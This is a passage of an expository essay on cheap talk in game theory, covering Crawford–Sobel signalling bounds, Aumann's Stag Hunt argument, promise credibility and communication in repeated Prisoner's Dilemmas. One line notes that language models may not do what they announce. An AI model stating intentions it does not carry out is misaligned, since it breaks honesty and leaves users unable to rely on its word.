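Chicken passes this test because a driver's worst Nash equilibrium gives 3, while a driver told "pacific" in the three-card scheme expects 5.5. If one driver quits, the other can be aggressive, which gives the quitter 3 and the punisher 10. But Hubáček and colleagues constructed infinitely many games, with four or more actions per player, that fail the test. In these games, both players would prefer a certain correlated equilibrium to any Nash equilibrium, but they cannot reach its payoffs through encrypted talk without relying on an empty threat.

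### Private signals before the talk

Two players can also observe private but related signals before they talk. In Chicken, such signals could replace the conversation, because they could be the moves on the mediator's cards. Signals before a conversation are more useful when the players have private information, which a device that only sends signals cannot collect.

Vida and Forges proved that with suitable signals, two players can achieve essentially every communication equilibrium by talking. One player might learn something useful and then stop cooperating before the other has learned anything. Their construction addresses this by using the signals to pick one round of the conversation as the real one, without revealing which to the players. The players exchange coded messages in every round and find out only afterwards whether that round counted. A player who cheats will probably do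 so in a round that reveals nothing, and the other can then punish the cheating while neither has learned anything.

The conversation is certain to end, but its length is not fixed in advance. Vida and Forges give an example in which no conversation with a preset maximum number of rounds would be enough. The players still depend on an outside source for their signals, but that source receives no information about them, which answers the objection that a mediator has to know everyone's secrets.

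### Talk about private information

Sometimes players can achieve as much by talking to each other as they could with a mediator. In the earlier example with two projects, player 1 can simply tell player 2 which one is good. Both want to choose it, so player 1 has no reason to lie, and each gets 1.

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe an employer choosing between a demanding and an undemanding job for Sally, who knows her own ability. If a job below her ability would bore her and one above it would overwhelm her, she tells the truth and the employer believes her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she always claims high ability, and the employer learns nothing.

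Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied what happens between these extremes. In the standard version of their model, a sender knows a number θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender sends one message, and the receiver then chooses a number y. The receiver wants y to equal θ and loses (y − θ)². The sender wants y to equal θ + b and loses (y − θ − b)², where the bias b is positive and known to both players. For example, the sender might be a department head who knows what a project needs and always wants a slightly bigger budget.

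Exact reports cannot be part of an equilibrium. If the receiver believed them, the sender would add b, and if the receiver subtracted b to compensate, the sender would add 2b, and so on. An equilibrium with vague reports is possible because, when the receiver has only a few possible responses, the next one up may be too high even for a sender who wants to exaggerate.

Suppose b = 0.1 and the sender says only whether θ is below or above 0.3. The receiver responds with the middle of the reported interval, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender with θ = 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, and so doesn't care which message to send. Senders with lower θ prefer 0.15 and senders with higher θ prefer 0.65, so all of them are willing to tell the truth.

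Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium divides the range into intervals like this, with the sender revealing only which interval contains θ. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the original proof and corrected them, so the theorem still holds.

To find how many intervals are possible, write θₙ for the boundary between interval n and the next one. A sender at the boundary must be indifferent, so θₙ + b must lie halfway between the middles of the two intervals:

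θₙ + b = ½ · [(θₙ₋₁ + θₙ)/2 + (θₙ + θₙ₊₁)/2].

Rearranging gives (θₙ₊₁ − θₙ) − (θₙ − θₙ₋₁) = 4b, so each interval is wider than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest has width w, then N intervals have a total width of Nw + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

2bN(N − 1) < 1.

With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. With b = 0.1, it is 0.4 for two and 1.2 for three, so two is the maximum. With b = 0.25, it is exactly 1 for two intervals, which is too large, so only babbling remains.

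| Bias b | Most intervals | Where they lie | Receiver's average loss | Sender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, 0.47 to 1 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 to 0.3, 0.3 to 1 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.083 | 0.146 |

High reports are the least precise because the sender is always tempted to overstate θ. This imprecision hurts the sender too. With b = 0.1, the sender's average loss is 0.041. If the sender could credibly promise to be honest, its average loss would fall to 0.01 and the receiver's to zero. But after learning θ, the sender would want to break the promise.

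### Wide channels between agents with different goals

The bound does not depend on the size of the channel. With b = 0.1, a sender who can choose among a million messages still conveys at most two different meanings. Garrido-Merchán concludes that widening the channel between learning agents with partly conflicting rewards will not make their communication more precise. A measurement of how much information such agents exchange would then mostly reflect how far their rewards diverge. As remedies, Garrido-Merchán proposes aligning the rewards, attaching a reward penalty to messages, or letting one agent commit in advance to how it will report.

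Garrido-Merchán also says that no architecture can exceed the bound. That claim is too strong outside this model, even for agents that have reached an equilibrium.

The bound depends on θ being able to take any value in the range, which means the sender can always exaggerate slightly. Suppose instead that θ can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and b is still 0.1. A sender with θ = 0 would like 0.1, which is closer to 0 than to 1/4, so the sender reports 0 honestly. The same reasoning applies to the other three values, so the sender can reveal all four. This works for any b up to 1/8. Wolitzky shows that it fails at b = 3/16, where a sender with θ = 0 would rather claim 1/4. Agents that discuss a few clearly different possibilities can therefore communicate precisely despite some conflict of interest.

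Having more than one thing to talk about can help too. Wolitzky describes a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants to sell one of them, no matter which. The value of each good to the buyer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. If the seller says nothing, the buyer expects either good to be worth 1/2 and buys half the time. If the seller says which good is better, the buyer expects it to be worth 2/3 and buys two thirds of the time. The seller gains nothing by lying or by telling the truth, because the buyer is equally likely to buy whichever good the seller names. Wolitzky doubts that this honesty would survive if the seller had small private reasons to prefer selling one of the goods.

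### Longer conversations

The bound also applies only to a single message. Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, showed that a long conversation can achieve more, even when only one side has anything to reveal. Wolitzky works through an example from Krishna and Morgan, again with b = 0.1. The sender first says whether θ is below 0.2. If it is, the receiver chooses 0.1. If not, the two hold a joint lottery that succeeds with probability 5/9. If the lottery succeeds, the sender also says whether θ is below 0.4, and the receiver chooses 0.3 if it is and 0.7 if not. If the lottery fails, the talk ends and the receiver chooses 0.6.

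A sender with θ = 0.2 would like 0.3. Reporting "low" leads to 0.1 and a loss of 0.04. Reporting "high" leads to 0.3 and no loss if the lottery succeeds, but to 0.6 and a loss of 0.09 if it fails. The average loss from reporting "high" is 4/9 × 0.09, which is also 0.04. The risk of failure is therefore just enough to keep senders below 0.2 honest. Without it, they would be tempted to report "high", and the more detailed conversation would break down.

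Conversation lowers the receiver's average loss to 0.0300, from 0.0308 with one message. This improvement is tiny, but conversation can do as well as the best mediator when the bias is below 1/8. No conversation can match the best mediator for biases above 1/8.

Longer talk makes more difference when interests are further apart. With one message, only babbling is possible once b reaches 1/4. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) reports that a second round of messages allows informative talk for b up to 1/√8, or about 0.35. For b between 1/8 and 1/√8, each further round improves the best equilibrium within the class of conversations the paper studies. Players with closer interests may therefore need fewer rounds, whereas with a single message, closer interests allow more intervals. Once b reaches 1/2, even a mediator cannot improve on babbling.

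### Which equilibrium the players reach

Games in which players can talk usually have many equilibria, and none of these proofs shows which one the players will reach. In Crawford and Sobel's model, if there is an equilibrium with three intervals, there are also equilibria with two and with one.

In the version above, both players do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals. Wolitzky presents an argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel for expecting them to reach it. Since everyone expects exaggeration, a sender with θ = 0 should be able to admit it and be believed, so an equilibrium is suspect if that sender would gain by doing so. With b = 0.1, this sender wants the receiver to choose 0.1. Under babbling the receiver chooses 0.5, so the sender would rather admit that θ = 0 and get 0. With two intervals the receiver chooses 0.15, which is closer to 0.1 than 0 is, so the sender would not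 gain by admitting it. Of the two equilibria, the argument therefore rules out only babbling.

Farrell and Rabin show that the most informative equilibrium is not always the most plausible. In another of their examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she reveals it, the employer hires her for that task, and she gets 2. If she reveals nothing, the employer makes her a manager so she can choose the task herself, and she gets 3. There is an equilibrium in which she reveals the task, but it requires the employer to treat even "I won't tell you" as naming one of the tasks. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd for people who share a language. They also reject the idea that talk reliably leads to an efficient outcome, or even to a Nash equilibrium. Players who prefer different equilibria may each argue for their own, and Farrell and Rabin doubt that such players would settle on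 a fair lottery just because one exists.

Agents that start without a shared language may also learn codes that other agents misread. Garrido-Merchán describes a sender who sees whether the world is in state A or B, and a receiver who has to name the state. Both get 1 if the receiver is right and 0 if not. With two symbols they can always get 1, but either symbol can stand for either state, so there are two perfect codes. Separately trained pairs may learn opposite ones. A receiver matched with the other pair's sender would then be wrong every time, whereas one who ignored the messages and guessed would be right half the time.

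## When a stated intention should be believed

Players who share a language still have to decide whether to believe each other. In the Stag Hunt, hunting stag is the better choice only for a player who is more than 7/8 sure that the other will do the same. A promise to hunt stag seems to solve this, because a speaker who is believed does better by keeping the promise than by breaking it.

Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that such promises are worthless. His argument has four steps:

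1. Each player wants the other to take the risk, whatever they plan to do themselves. Even a player who plans to play safe gets 8 if the other takes the risk and only 7 if not.
2. So if a promise to take the risk has any chance of influencing the other player, everyone will make it, whatever they plan.
3. Since players with either plan make the same promise, hearing it reveals nothing about the speaker's plan.
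4. Both players should therefore do what they would have done without talking.

*Language, Meaning and Games* (Demichelis and Weibull, 2008) quotes the story Aumann used to make the point. Alice is cautious and would play safe without an agreement. She and Bob agree to take the risk, then choose separately. Alice realises that even if Bob distrusts her and means to play safe, he still wants her to take the risk, because he then gets 8 instead of 7. Neither learns anything from the other's agreement, so Alice plays safe.

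Aumann concludes only that talk changes nothing, so two players who would have taken the risk anyway will still take it. Even so, Charness quotes John Harsanyi as writing in 1995 that Aumann had convinced him to rely on risk dominance alone. Harsanyi had earlier developed a theory with Reinhard Selten in which players choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium in games like this one.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) point out in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* that Aumann's argument does not apply if playing safe gives the same payoff whatever the other player does, because a player who planned to play safe would then gain nothing from a false promise.

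### Two tests of credibility

Farrell and Rabin distinguish two tests that a listener can apply to a stated intention. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it, which means that the announced action and the listener's best response to it form a Nash equilibrium. A message is self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true.

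Suppose Susan and Roberto want to eat together, and their town has three equally good restaurants. Susan tells Roberto that she is going to the second one. If he believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. If she were going somewhere else, she would not want him to believe her. For these two reasons, Farrell and Rabin expect Roberto to believe her.

Promises and threats in the three games do less well:

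| Message | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt: "I will take the risk" | Yes. If the listener believes it, keeping it pays 9 and breaking it pays 8. | No. A speaker who plans to play safe gets 8 if the listener believes it and 7 if not. |
| Chicken: "I will be aggressive" | Yes. If the listener believes it and swerves, keeping it pays 10 and breaking it pays 8. | No. A speaker who plans to swerve gets 8 if the listener believes it and 3 if the listener expects a swerve. |
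| Chicken: "I will swerve" | Yes. If the listener believes it and is aggressive, keeping it pays 3 and breaking it pays 0. | No speaker wants the listener to believe it, because it makes the listener aggressive. |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: "I will cooperate" | No. Defecting pays more whatever the listener does. | No. A speaker who plans to defect gets 5 if the message brings cooperation and 1 if not. |

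The self-signalling test fails in all three games because the cooperative action always raises the other player's payoff. Speakers therefore always want the listener to cooperate and will send any message that makes this more likely. Only the self-committing test separates the Prisoner's Dilemma from the other two games. Farrell and Rabin conclude that a credible message must at least be self-committing, but they disagree with Aumann about whether that can be enough.

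Farrell and Rabin also apply the tests to two firms that compete month after month. One firm offers to cut its output if the other does the same, and each would go back to full competition if the other cheated. If the firms care enough about future profits, the offer is self-committing. It is not self-signalling, because a firm that means to cheat still profits from its rival's restraint until the rival finds out. It would become self-signalling if a firm that cheated ended up sufficiently worse off than if there had never been a deal. Farrell and Rabin do not conclude that such offers are harmless, and they note that competition law does not treat them that way.

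### Deciding after speaking

Aumann's argument describes speakers who already have a plan when they make their promise. In a 1988 passage that Charness quotes, Joseph Farrell found the argument compelling if a player chooses an action before a message, but thought the matter unclear if the message comes first. A speaker who has not yet decided can reason that the listener will probably believe the promise and that keeping it will then bring a higher payoff than breaking it, so making the promise gives the speaker a reason to keep it.

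According to this reply, the third step fails because the speaker has no settled plan for the promise to reveal or conceal. The reply holds only if the speaker expects the listener to believe the promise, because a speaker who expects distrust has no reason to keep it. Charness therefore regards both positions as internally consistent.

In 1996 Farrell and Rabin acknowledged that Aumann's argument had force but wrote that "we suspect that cheap talk will do a good deal" to get the hunters to hunt the stag. They rejected Aumann's conclusion without saying which of his premises was wrong. In the same article, they remarked that people seem to lie less, and to doubt each other less, than game theory predicts.

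Aumann's argument is much stronger when the speaker's behaviour is settled in advance. Suppose some speakers have private reasons to play safe whatever happens, and the rest would take the risk with a willing partner. Both kinds want the listener to take the risk, so both promise to take it themselves, and the listener learns nothing from the promise. The listener should then take the risk only if fewer than one speaker in eight will play safe regardless. In *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, Baliga and Morris (2002) studied games in which one player has this sort of private information, and identified a class of them in which messages are self-committing but not self-signalling, and talk has no effect.

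Standard game theory has difficulty accounting for Farrell's distinction between choosing the message first and choosing the action first. The listener sees the message but not the action, so the order should not matter. Zultan's *Timing of Messages and the Aumann Conjecture* makes it matter by modelling the sender as several selves who decide separately.

### Believing whatever could be true

In the model in *Believing When Credible* (Schlag and Vida, 2020), the speaker first makes clear what the possible messages are, for example "risk" or "safe", and then sends one. The speaker then acts, and the listener responds without seeing that action. A set of messages is credible if, for each message in it, the game has a Nash equilibrium in which the speaker does what the message states. The model requires the listener to believe any message from a credible set.

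In the Stag Hunt, the listener will believe an announcement of either "risk" or "safe", because each fits an equilibrium. The speaker prefers the equilibrium with a payoff of 9, so the only outcome left is both players taking the risk. The theory also allows an equilibrium in which the speaker reveals nothing and both still take the risk, because both know that the speaker could have made a credible announcement.

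Schlag and Vida accept that a speaker would want the listener to take the risk whatever the speaker planned to do. Like Farrell, they deny that this makes the promise uninformative. Their listener believes a message as long as it is self-committing.

The same rule does not produce mutual cooperation in Chicken. The speaker announces aggression and the listener swerves, which avoids a crash but gives the speaker 10 and the listener only 3.

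Credibility also depends on whether the speaker talks before or after acting. A speaker who has already played safe in the Stag Hunt gains by claiming to have taken the risk, so the detailed messages are no longer credible and all three Nash equilibria of the game remain possible.

The theory cannot exclude bad equilibria in one game where each player has three actions, even though both players always receive the same payoff. The best equilibrium gives each player 5, and two others give less than 1. In all three, the speaker plays the best action with some probability, so the speaker can never truthfully rule it out. The theory requires every message in the set to be believable, so it allows no informative messages, and without them the bad equilibria remain. If the speaker acts first and talks afterwards, the players reach 5, which is the reverse of what happens in the Stag Hunt.

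A more basic weakness is that Schlag and Vida assume the trust that Aumann questioned. They show what follows if listeners believe messages whenever they can, but they don't explain why Alice should believe them.

### Limited reasoning and a preference for honesty

In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling (2010) model listeners who have a reason to believe a stated intention. Players in the model reason only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player chooses at random without understanding the payoffs, a level-1 player responds as well as possible to a level-0 player, a level-2 player to a level-1 player, and so on. Ellingsen and Östling also assume that a player who is indifferent between messages tells the truth.

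Suppose one player speaks before a Stag Hunt. A level-1 speaker expects the listener to choose at random. Playing safe then yields 7.5 on average, compared with 4.5 for taking the risk, so this speaker plays safe and says so. A level-1 listener expects an honest level-0 speaker, so it believes whatever it hears.

A level-2 speaker expects this trusting listener, so it promises to take the risk and does so. A level-2 listener expects a level-1 speaker to announce "safe". If it hears "risk" instead, it concludes that the speaker is at level 0 and therefore honest, so it takes the risk. Players at higher levels do the same. Any two players at level 2 or above therefore take the risk together when they can talk, whereas without talk every player from level 1 up plays safe.

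This account rejects Aumann's second step. In his argument, every speaker sees how a false promise could help them, but the listeners here think some speakers are too simple to exploit this. These listeners are often mistaken, since a level-2 listener may be facing a sophisticated speaker. *Let's talk it over*, which uses the same kind of model to study players who prefer different equilibria, concludes that the players' "agreements" do not reflect a full meeting of minds.

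Ellingsen and Östling find that without the small preference for honesty, players in their model behave exactly as they would if they could not talk.

Talk can also do harm in their model. In Chicken with the payoffs used here, when only one player speaks, exactly one player always swerves, and the average payoff is 6.5 each. Without talk, players at levels 1 and 3 swerve and players at level 2 do not. If the population contains only these three levels, and less than about 32 per cent of it is at level 2, enough pairs both swerve to bring the average above 6.5. Talk then lowers the average payoff, because it replaces mutual swerving with outcomes where only one player swerves.

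Demichelis and Weibull also assume that players prefer honesty, but they don't limit how well players reason. Their players choose honesty only when it doesn't reduce their payoff. Suppose that everyone promises to take the risk, nobody believes it, and everyone plays safe. Players then gain nothing by lying, so they prefer to say honestly that they will play safe. Once nobody makes the promise any more, a few players can use it to recognise each other and take the risk together. Demichelis and Weibull prove that in a large population with a shared language, only the efficient outcome is evolutionarily stable. Their model rejects the assumption, behind Aumann's second step, that players do not mind lying.

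Heller (2014), in *Language, Meaning, and Games*, objects that the result depends on players preferring honesty only when lying would pay equally well. If lying instead carries a small penalty that players weigh against their other payoffs, inefficient outcomes can be stable again. In his example, the players get 3, 2 or 1 each if they choose the same one of three actions, and nothing if they choose different ones. In one stable outcome, both players send each of four messages about equally often, then choose the action worth 1 if their messages match and the action worth 2 if they differ. Each player gets about 1.75 on average instead of 3.

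Heller's example needs three actions. He also reports earlier proofs that with two actions and many possible messages, only nearly efficient outcomes are stable, even if lying carries no penalty. His objection is therefore weaker for the Stag Hunt, which has two actions.

A larger dislike of lying would answer Aumann's argument more directly. If making a false promise lowers the speaker's payoff by more than one point, the promise is self-signalling, because a player who plans to play safe gets less than 7 by deceiving a trusting listener and at least 7 by being honest.

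### What a learner goes by

Alice works out why Bob would make his promise, whereas a simple learner only adjusts to what happened after it heard the same message before. Charness similarly argues that people who want the highest payoff should look at what speakers do after a given signal. In Aumann's Stag Hunt, trusting a promise gives the higher expected payoff if speakers keep more than seven promises in eight. In laboratory tests with this threshold, speakers fell short of it in the experiment by Clark and colleagues, keeping 45 per cent of their promises, but passed it in Charness's, keeping 89 per cent.

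A learner that starts without a language has no literal meaning to believe or doubt. In theories like Schlag and Vida's, the listener understands "I will take the risk" from the start. To an untrained agent, it is only a symbol that gains meaning if it predicts what the sender does. Language models start with the ordinary meanings of words, but they still may not do what they announce.

The same threshold applies to speakers, who gain by keeping a promise only if listeners respond by taking the risk more than seven times in eight. Two habits can therefore sustain themselves among learners. In one, speakers keep their promises and listeners trust them, so promises are reliable, as Farrell hoped. In the other, speakers promise but play safe and listeners ignore them, so promises are empty, as Aumann argued.

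Whether a message is self-signalling affects which habit develops, even among agents that cannot apply the test. Suppose most agents play safe, but a few listeners have begun to take the risk when they receive the message "risk". A speaker that plays safe gets 8 instead of 7 when it sends "risk" to one of these listeners, so it learns to send that message. The message then becomes a worse predictor of risk-taking, and listeners learn to ignore it. If playing safe always gave 7, these speakers would gain nothing by sending "risk", so the message would be more likely to stay accurate.

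Once listeners trust a message, the speaker learns to do what it said only if the message is self-committing, meaning that the speaker does best by following through when it is believed. In the Stag Hunt, a speaker that breaks a trusted promise loses a point, so it learns to keep its promises. It learns to break them in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where breaking a trusted promise earns it 5 points instead of 3.

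## Why talk alone fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and what has to be added

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate is not even self-committing. A short calculation shows that more elaborate communication, such as a mediator's secret recommendations or a long encrypted conversation, cannot support cooperation either if the players meet only once.

Let x be the probability that a mediator recommends cooperation to both players, and y the probability that it recommends cooperation to player 1 and defection to player 2. When player 1 hears "cooperate", obeying is worth 3x + 0y and defecting is worth 5x + 1y. Player 1 therefore obeys only if

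3x ≥ 5x + y, which means 0 ≥ 2x + y.

Probabilities cannot be negative, so x and y are both zero. The same reasoning applies to player 2. Mutual defection is therefore the only correlated equilibrium.

Letting players send reports to the mediator does not change this result. Whatever player 1 reports, player 1 can ignore the advice and defect, which gains at least one point whenever the advice was to cooperate. So no communication equilibrium includes any cooperation either, and by the revelation principle, neither does any equilibrium of any other system of non-binding talk. The same argument rules out strictly dominated actions in every game, because it relies only on cooperation being strictly dominated.

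Even coarse correlated equilibrium rules out cooperation. It requires only that no player gain by ignoring the recommendations and always playing one fixed action. Always defecting earns player 1 exactly 2x + y more than obeying, so x and y must again be zero.

The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has no cooperative equilibrium, with or without messages. If self-interested agents cooperate in a stable way, their game must differ in some way from the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

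### Meeting again

One possible difference is that the players expect to meet again. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a point in the next round is worth compared with a point now. It can also represent the chance of a next round.

Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, and from then on both defect forever. A player who defects gains 2 points at once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). The later losses are worth 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + …, or 2δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 2 when δ is 1/2 or more, so a player then gains nothing overall by defecting. The threat is believable because a player who expects the other to defect does best by defecting too.

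The players must not know which round will be the last. If they did, they would both defect in that round, so they would have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

This arrangement needs no messages. Awaya and Krishna (2019) note in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* that if the players see each other's actions, or all see the same imperfect evidence of them, talk does not let them reach any new equilibrium payoffs at a given level of patience. This assumes that the players share a random device, such as a public coin. Talk may still help them choose an equilibrium, since defecting in every round is also an equilibrium.

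### When players see different evidence

Messages become more valuable when each player has only private, unreliable evidence of what the others did. The standard example is George Stigler's 1964 model of secret price cuts. Several firms agree to charge a high price, but any of them can quietly offer discounts. Each firm sees only its own sales, and low sales could mean that a rival is cheating or just that few customers came.

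The threat of permanent defection doesn't work well here. A firm with low sales may suspect cheating while its rivals, whose sales were normal, see no reason for a price war. Also, if the firms' luck is unrelated and each firm expects the others to keep to the agreement, a firm with low sales should conclude that it was unlucky and that starting a price war would only hurt it. But if no firm reacts to low sales, every firm can cheat safely.

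Public reports give the firms a shared record, so they can all start punishing at the same time. In *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, Kandori and Matsushima (1998) constructed equilibria in which players voluntarily report what they have observed. They used these equilibria to prove folk theorems, which state that sufficiently patient players can come close to any feasible outcome that gives each more than they could secure alone.

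The reports have to be honest, though, and a firm that reports low sales may start a price war that hurts the firm itself. Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, showed that this makes sanctions hard to enforce. With three or more players, the group may be able to detect a cheat without hearing from everyone, and Compte proved a folk theorem for that case. He also proved a weaker result for two players, who can almost always come close to an efficient outcome.

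Compte's players also punish each other less by waiting before they reveal what they saw. One bad month is weak evidence of cheating, so firms that reacted to every bad month would often punish each other for bad luck. A longer record makes it easier to tell cheating from bad luck.

None of these results shows that the players needed to talk. Awaya and Krishna quote Kandori and Matsushima acknowledging this gap, and report that Takuo Sugaya later proved a folk theorem without communication for a very general class of games. If players are patient enough, they can usually cooperate without messages. Awaya and Krishna therefore asked what talk adds when the players' patience is fixed.

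### How comparing reports exposes a cheat

A small example, adapted to the payoffs used throughout, illustrates their mechanism. Two inspectors examine the same batch of goods each week, and half of all batches are faulty. An inspector who does the work reaches the right verdict 99 times in 100. One who skips it gets a meaningless reading, equally likely to be "sound" or "faulty". Working counts as cooperating and skipping as defecting, with the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The inspectors cannot see each other work. They also don't observe their payoffs along the way, a simplification that Awaya and Krishna make in their own example and note is not essential.

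Without talk, the inspectors cannot cooperate, however patient they are. Each inspector gets a "faulty" reading half the time, whether or not the other did the work. So if one skips every week, the other sees nothing unusual and behaves, on average, as before. Skipping gains at least one point every time and never leads to punishment.

With talk, they can proceed as follows:

1. In the first week, both do the work, and each gets a private verdict.
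2. Both announce their verdicts at the same moment.
3. As long as their announcements have matched every week, both keep working.
4. After the first mismatch, both skip the work forever.

If both work, their verdicts differ only when exactly one is wrong, which happens just under 2 per cent of the time (2 × 0.01 × 0.99). If one skips the work, the announcements differ half the time, whatever the skipper announces, because the skipper doesn't know what the other found.

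An inspector who has done the work has good reason to be honest. The other inspector almost certainly reached the same verdict, so lying would raise the chance of a mismatch from about 2 per cent to about 98 per cent.

Inspectors who are patient enough also do better by doing the work. With δ = 0.9, following the plan earns an average of about 2.70 points a week, counting later weeks for less, while skipping once and then returning to the plan earns about 2.16. The plan works once δ reaches about 0.68, which is higher than the 1/2 needed when players see each other's actions because cheating here goes unpunished half the time.

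Talk therefore raises the best equilibrium payoff from 1 to at least 2.70, although sending messages has no direct effect on payoffs and nobody can verify them. The reports are checked against each other, so they must be announced simultaneously. Otherwise, a skipper who spoke second would repeat what the first inspector said.

The plan is also wasteful, because two honest inspectors will disagree after about 50 weeks on average and then never cooperate again. With more inspectors, this happens sooner. If ten all had to agree, honest mistakes would have a nearly 10 per cent chance of ending cooperation each week. When there are more than two possible readings, requiring exact agreement can even encourage lying, because a player who gets a rare reading may do better to report a common one that the partner is more likely to have seen.

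Awaya and Krishna's general construction replaces the all-or-nothing rule with a score that makes cooperation more likely to continue when the reports are closer to each other. They design the score so that a cooperating player maximises the chance of continued cooperation by reporting honestly, and so that defecting lowers that chance whatever the player reports.

### Proving that the talk is necessary

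To show that talk is necessary, Awaya and Krishna also had to prove an upper limit on what players can achieve without it. This is difficult because each player's behaviour may depend on a long private history. They therefore considered only one kind of deviation, a permanent switch to a single action.

Let η be the most that a change in one player's action can shift the probabilities of what the others observe in a single round. After t rounds, a permanent switch can have shifted the probabilities of the others' private histories by at most tη. If η is small, the others can hardly tell that anything has changed, so they can't punish the switch much. Awaya and Krishna show that the most a player can lose through punishment, per round on average, is

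ε = 2ηMδ²/(1 − δ),

where M is the size of the largest payoff in the game, ignoring its sign. In equilibrium, no player can gain more than this by ignoring everything and always playing one action. This is the condition for coarse correlated equilibrium with a tolerance of ε. Every equilibrium payoff of the repeated game without talk is therefore also the payoff of such an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in a single round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an exact one allows no cooperation, so a small ε allows very little.

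Their theorem combines the two parts to show that, for any sufficiently high, fixed discount factor, talk allows higher total payoffs than any equilibrium without it, provided that private observations reveal little about the other players' actions and agree closely when everyone cooperates. In one example with δ = 0.8, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0. Without talk, no equilibrium that treats the players equally gives them more than 0.768 each, while with talk they can get 1.887. In an earlier paper, published in 2016, Awaya and Krishna obtained this kind of result for two firms that can secretly cut prices.

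Talk can also support cooperation when each player's private signals are somewhat informative on their own. *Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) studies players who can revise their actions at very short intervals and who each receive occasional private signals. In one example, signals arrive slightly more often when players defect, so each player learns something from its own signals, but constant defection is still the only equilibrium without talk. The players' signals disagree ten times as often when someone defects as when both cooperate, and by comparing them the players can get at least 89 per cent of the gain from full cooperation.

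Whether talk helps depends on how the players' signals are related. Awaya and Krishna reverse their example so that the signals match when both players defect and are unrelated otherwise. A player can then defect and report the result of a coin toss. The reports look exactly as they would if that player had cooperated, so comparing them cannot expose the defection. Cooperation is impossible with or without talk, however patient the players are.

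Some players can also cooperate without talk even when they cannot detect a deviation. In Awaya and Krishna's variant of rock–paper–scissors, players get 10 each if they choose the same action. Otherwise, the winner gets 11 and the loser gets 0. The only correlated equilibrium of a single round gives each player 7. In the repeated game, players who have just matched receive the same random signal, and each uses it to choose the next action. A player who deviates for the extra point loses this shared signal and may then mismatch for several rounds. The signals coordinate the players as a mediator would, so reasonably patient players can get 10 in every round.

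### Talking away the punishment

If players can talk about what they saw, they can also talk about whether to carry out a punishment. After a mismatch, the two inspectors are supposed to skip their work forever and get 1 point a week each. Either of them could suggest starting again, which would be worth 2.70 to each of them. But if they expect to forgive each other, a mismatch brings no punishment, so both will skip from the beginning. The same objection applies when players who see everything threaten each other with permanent defection.

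In 1989, Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin, among others, studied which agreements can survive such renegotiation. One natural requirement is that an agreement should never lead the players into a situation where they would all rather switch to another part of the same agreement. An agreement that can lead to permanent mutual defection fails this requirement, because both players would then rather return to the cooperative part.

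Cooperation can pass the test if the punishment benefits the player who was cheated. Suppose that if player 1 defects, they must cooperate for one round while player 2 defects, and then both return to cooperating. Player 2 gets 5 points in the punishment round, so they won't agree to skip it. Player 1 gains 2 points by defecting but then gets 0 instead of 3 in the punishment round, so they have no incentive to defect if δ is at least 2/3. Player 1 also accepts the punishment, because refusing would gain them 1 point now but lose them 3 in the next round by delaying the return to cooperation.

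Players who are somewhat more patient can therefore keep cooperating despite renegotiation if they know who cheated. The inspectors don't know, because a mismatch doesn't reveal which of them skipped the work. So renegotiation is a more serious problem where exchanging reports is most useful.

Renegotiation may do less harm in larger groups. *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement* (Ali, Miller and Yang, 2017) studies groups in which many partners punish someone who cheats one of them. If everyone can see what happens, the possibility of renegotiation does not weaken this enforcement. Even when partners observe only their own dealings, renegotiation between pairs does not weaken it if one principal deals with many agents who can talk to each other.

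The objection also has an odd consequence for competition law. The Sherman Act prohibits firms in the United States from meeting to discuss prices. *Do Meetings in Smoke-Filled Rooms Facilitate Collusion?* (McCutcheon, 1997) argues that a law that makes such meetings only moderately costly may help firms collude, because it helps prevent renegotiation. Firms might accept the risk of a small penalty for one meeting to set up a cartel, but not for further meetings to call off punishments.

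People do not always behave as this theory predicts. *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014) found in a laboratory experiment that the chance to renegotiate increased collusion. In an earlier version of the paper, Cooper and Kühn suggested that renegotiation gave participants a highly effective way to punish each other at little loss to themselves. If so, the theory was wrong to assume that players would use the second conversation only to forgive.

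### Handing over the move

Repetition makes cooperation possible by adding later rounds, but players who meet only once need some other way to bind themselves. *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) studies mediators who can act on behalf of any player who lets them. Players who decline play the game themselves. Brokers in financial markets and routers in communication networks already have this kind of power.

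Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, applies the idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma. The mediator announces in advance that if both players sign up, it will cooperate for both of them, and that if only one signs up, it will defect for that player. Each player now has three options instead of two. With the payoffs used here, a player gets:

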